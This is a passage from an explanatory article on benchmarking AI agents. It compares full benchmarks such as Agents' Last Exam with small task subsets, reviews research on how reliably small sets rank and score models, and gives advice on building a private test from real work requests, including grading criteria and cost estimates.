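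The leading models also have similar strengths. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 both did best in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, and worst in education. This suggests that combining them may help less, although similar averages by field don't show that they fail on the same tasks.

The published scores for Agents' Last Exam come from only about 150 of its 1,490 tasks. Sun and colleagues keep most of the rest private to stop developers from training on them, and another 323 were still awaiting a final check. The public tasks average two or three for each of the 55 fields, which is enough to compare models across the whole range of work but far too few to choose one for a particular field. Running a leading agent once on one task costs $3 to $10 on average, so running it once on all 1,490 would cost roughly $4,500 to $15,000.

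### The case for a small set

Some researchers think that most of this effort is unnecessary. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) showed that 100 carefully chosen questions could accurately estimate a model's score on the 14,000 in MMLU. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) applied the same idea to whole benchmarks. Using the public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, it found that two numbers per model explained more than 90% of the variation on the benchmarks that the models shared. Its program used a model's scores on five benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1) to predict its other scores, with a median error of 3.9 points.

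*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) explains which benchmarks to choose. Suppose three chemistry tests have a correlation of 0.95 with one another, and a fourth test, of some unusual skill, is unrelated to the others. The score on one chemistry test explains 0.95², or 90%, of the variation in each of the other two, while the score on the unusual test doesn't help predict any of the others. A good small set therefore includes one chemistry test and leaves out the unusual one unless the budget is generous. On eleven collections of scores, benchmarks selected this way predicted the missing scores best.

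That works well for predicting an average but not for measuring an unusual skill, which may be all that a reader with unusual work cares about. Shi and colleagues' results show the same limit. Three tasks from each benchmark recovered the ranking of their 16 systems with an average rank correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.99 on a benchmark of web searches that resembled one another, but 0.75 on CyberGym, a security benchmark with more varied tasks.

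Small sets are also better at ranking models than at scoring them. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a fixed set of 40 tasks kept about 97% of pairs of systems in the same order as the full test, using 17% of the runs. But its scores differed from the full test's by 2.5 points on average, and one was off by 11. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) reports that across ten agent benchmarks, scores on a random tenth of the tasks differed from the full score by 5.5 points on average, and scores on a random half by 1.8.

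Errors of this size don't matter when comparing a strong model with a weak one, but they hide the differences among leaders. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) tested how far apart two models must be for a small set of questions to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. No method of selecting ten questions could do this for models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, about half of the comparisons among models of the same size were unreliable. Ranking models of similar strength often took 250 questions, and with that many, a random sample did about as well as a careful selection.

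The most serious limit is with the newest and strongest models, which are the ones people most want to compare. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks. All of them learn from the results of earlier models, and their predictions got much worse for models stronger than those. Zeng and Papailiopoulos are more optimistic, since their median error on 27 newly released models was 4.8 points, but that is still larger than most gaps at the top of a leaderboard. They also point out that running the full test shows where a model fails and whether it may have seen the questions before, which a predicted score can't.

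The two sides agree more than they seem to. Hardy and colleagues' set is small, at 126 tasks, but it covers nine benchmarks. A test with a few tasks of each of many kinds is good for ranking models in general, but weaker for judging them on any one kind of work.

### Building a test from one's own work

Someone who needs a model for a particular job can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing models on that job. The tasks should come from real requests, because people who invent tasks tend to invent tidy ones. For ShellBench, a program sorted more than 10 million requests to personal assistants into groups with similar meanings. A language model then checked that the requests in each of the 250 largest groups belonged together and wrote a typical scenario for each group. Developers built tasks from these scenarios, with messy files and out-of-date records. A few hundred past requests, sorted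 by hand, would be enough for a company.

Finished projects make the best tasks, since the finished work is also a reference answer. Professionals contributed such projects to Agents' Last Exam, and its rules for accepting them suit a private test too. A task should use the software that people in the job use, cover a whole piece of work instead of one step, and have a result that a grader can check. "Reproduce this game" meets the last rule because a program can compare the maps and characters with the original, while "Design a game with monsters" does not.

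The mix of tasks matters more than the total number. If the work has three kinds of task, the test needs all three, weighted by how often each comes up or how much it is worth. Adding a fourth kind would only waste money, because the buyer wants to know the models' strengths on those three. If the work is unpredictable, it is better to test many kinds with a few tasks each. With the variances from the invented example, a 60-task test has a reliability of 0.71 when it covers three kinds and 0.86 when it covers ten.

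The results for each kind of task are worth keeping separate because they show whether a second model would add anything. In Lee's study, a table of results by task type provided most of the benefit of a router. Anyone who uses the test to choose a router or a committee of models should set aside some of the tasks to check the choice.

Grading criteria need a trial run. In ShellBench's restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed, and 518 failed only because they didn't name the files behind the choice. Without that requirement, the pass rate would have been 87% instead of 26%. The criteria should match what the user would reject, and someone booking dinner, unlike an auditor, doesn't need the file names. Someone should also read every task that all the models fail, since it may be broken.

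Each model should run in the scaffold that the buyer will use, and should try each task more than once if the budget allows. The long professional tasks in Agents' Last Exam cost $3 to $10 an attempt. At that price, testing three models three times each on 60 tasks would cost about $1,600 to $5,400. Shorter tasks cost much less. The buyer should keep the tasks private and replace them once every model can do them.

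A test with sixty tasks can tell models apart only if they differ a lot. When two models score too close together to tell apart, price is a sensible way to choose between them. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of attempts at an estimated $1.10 each, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% at $0.19.
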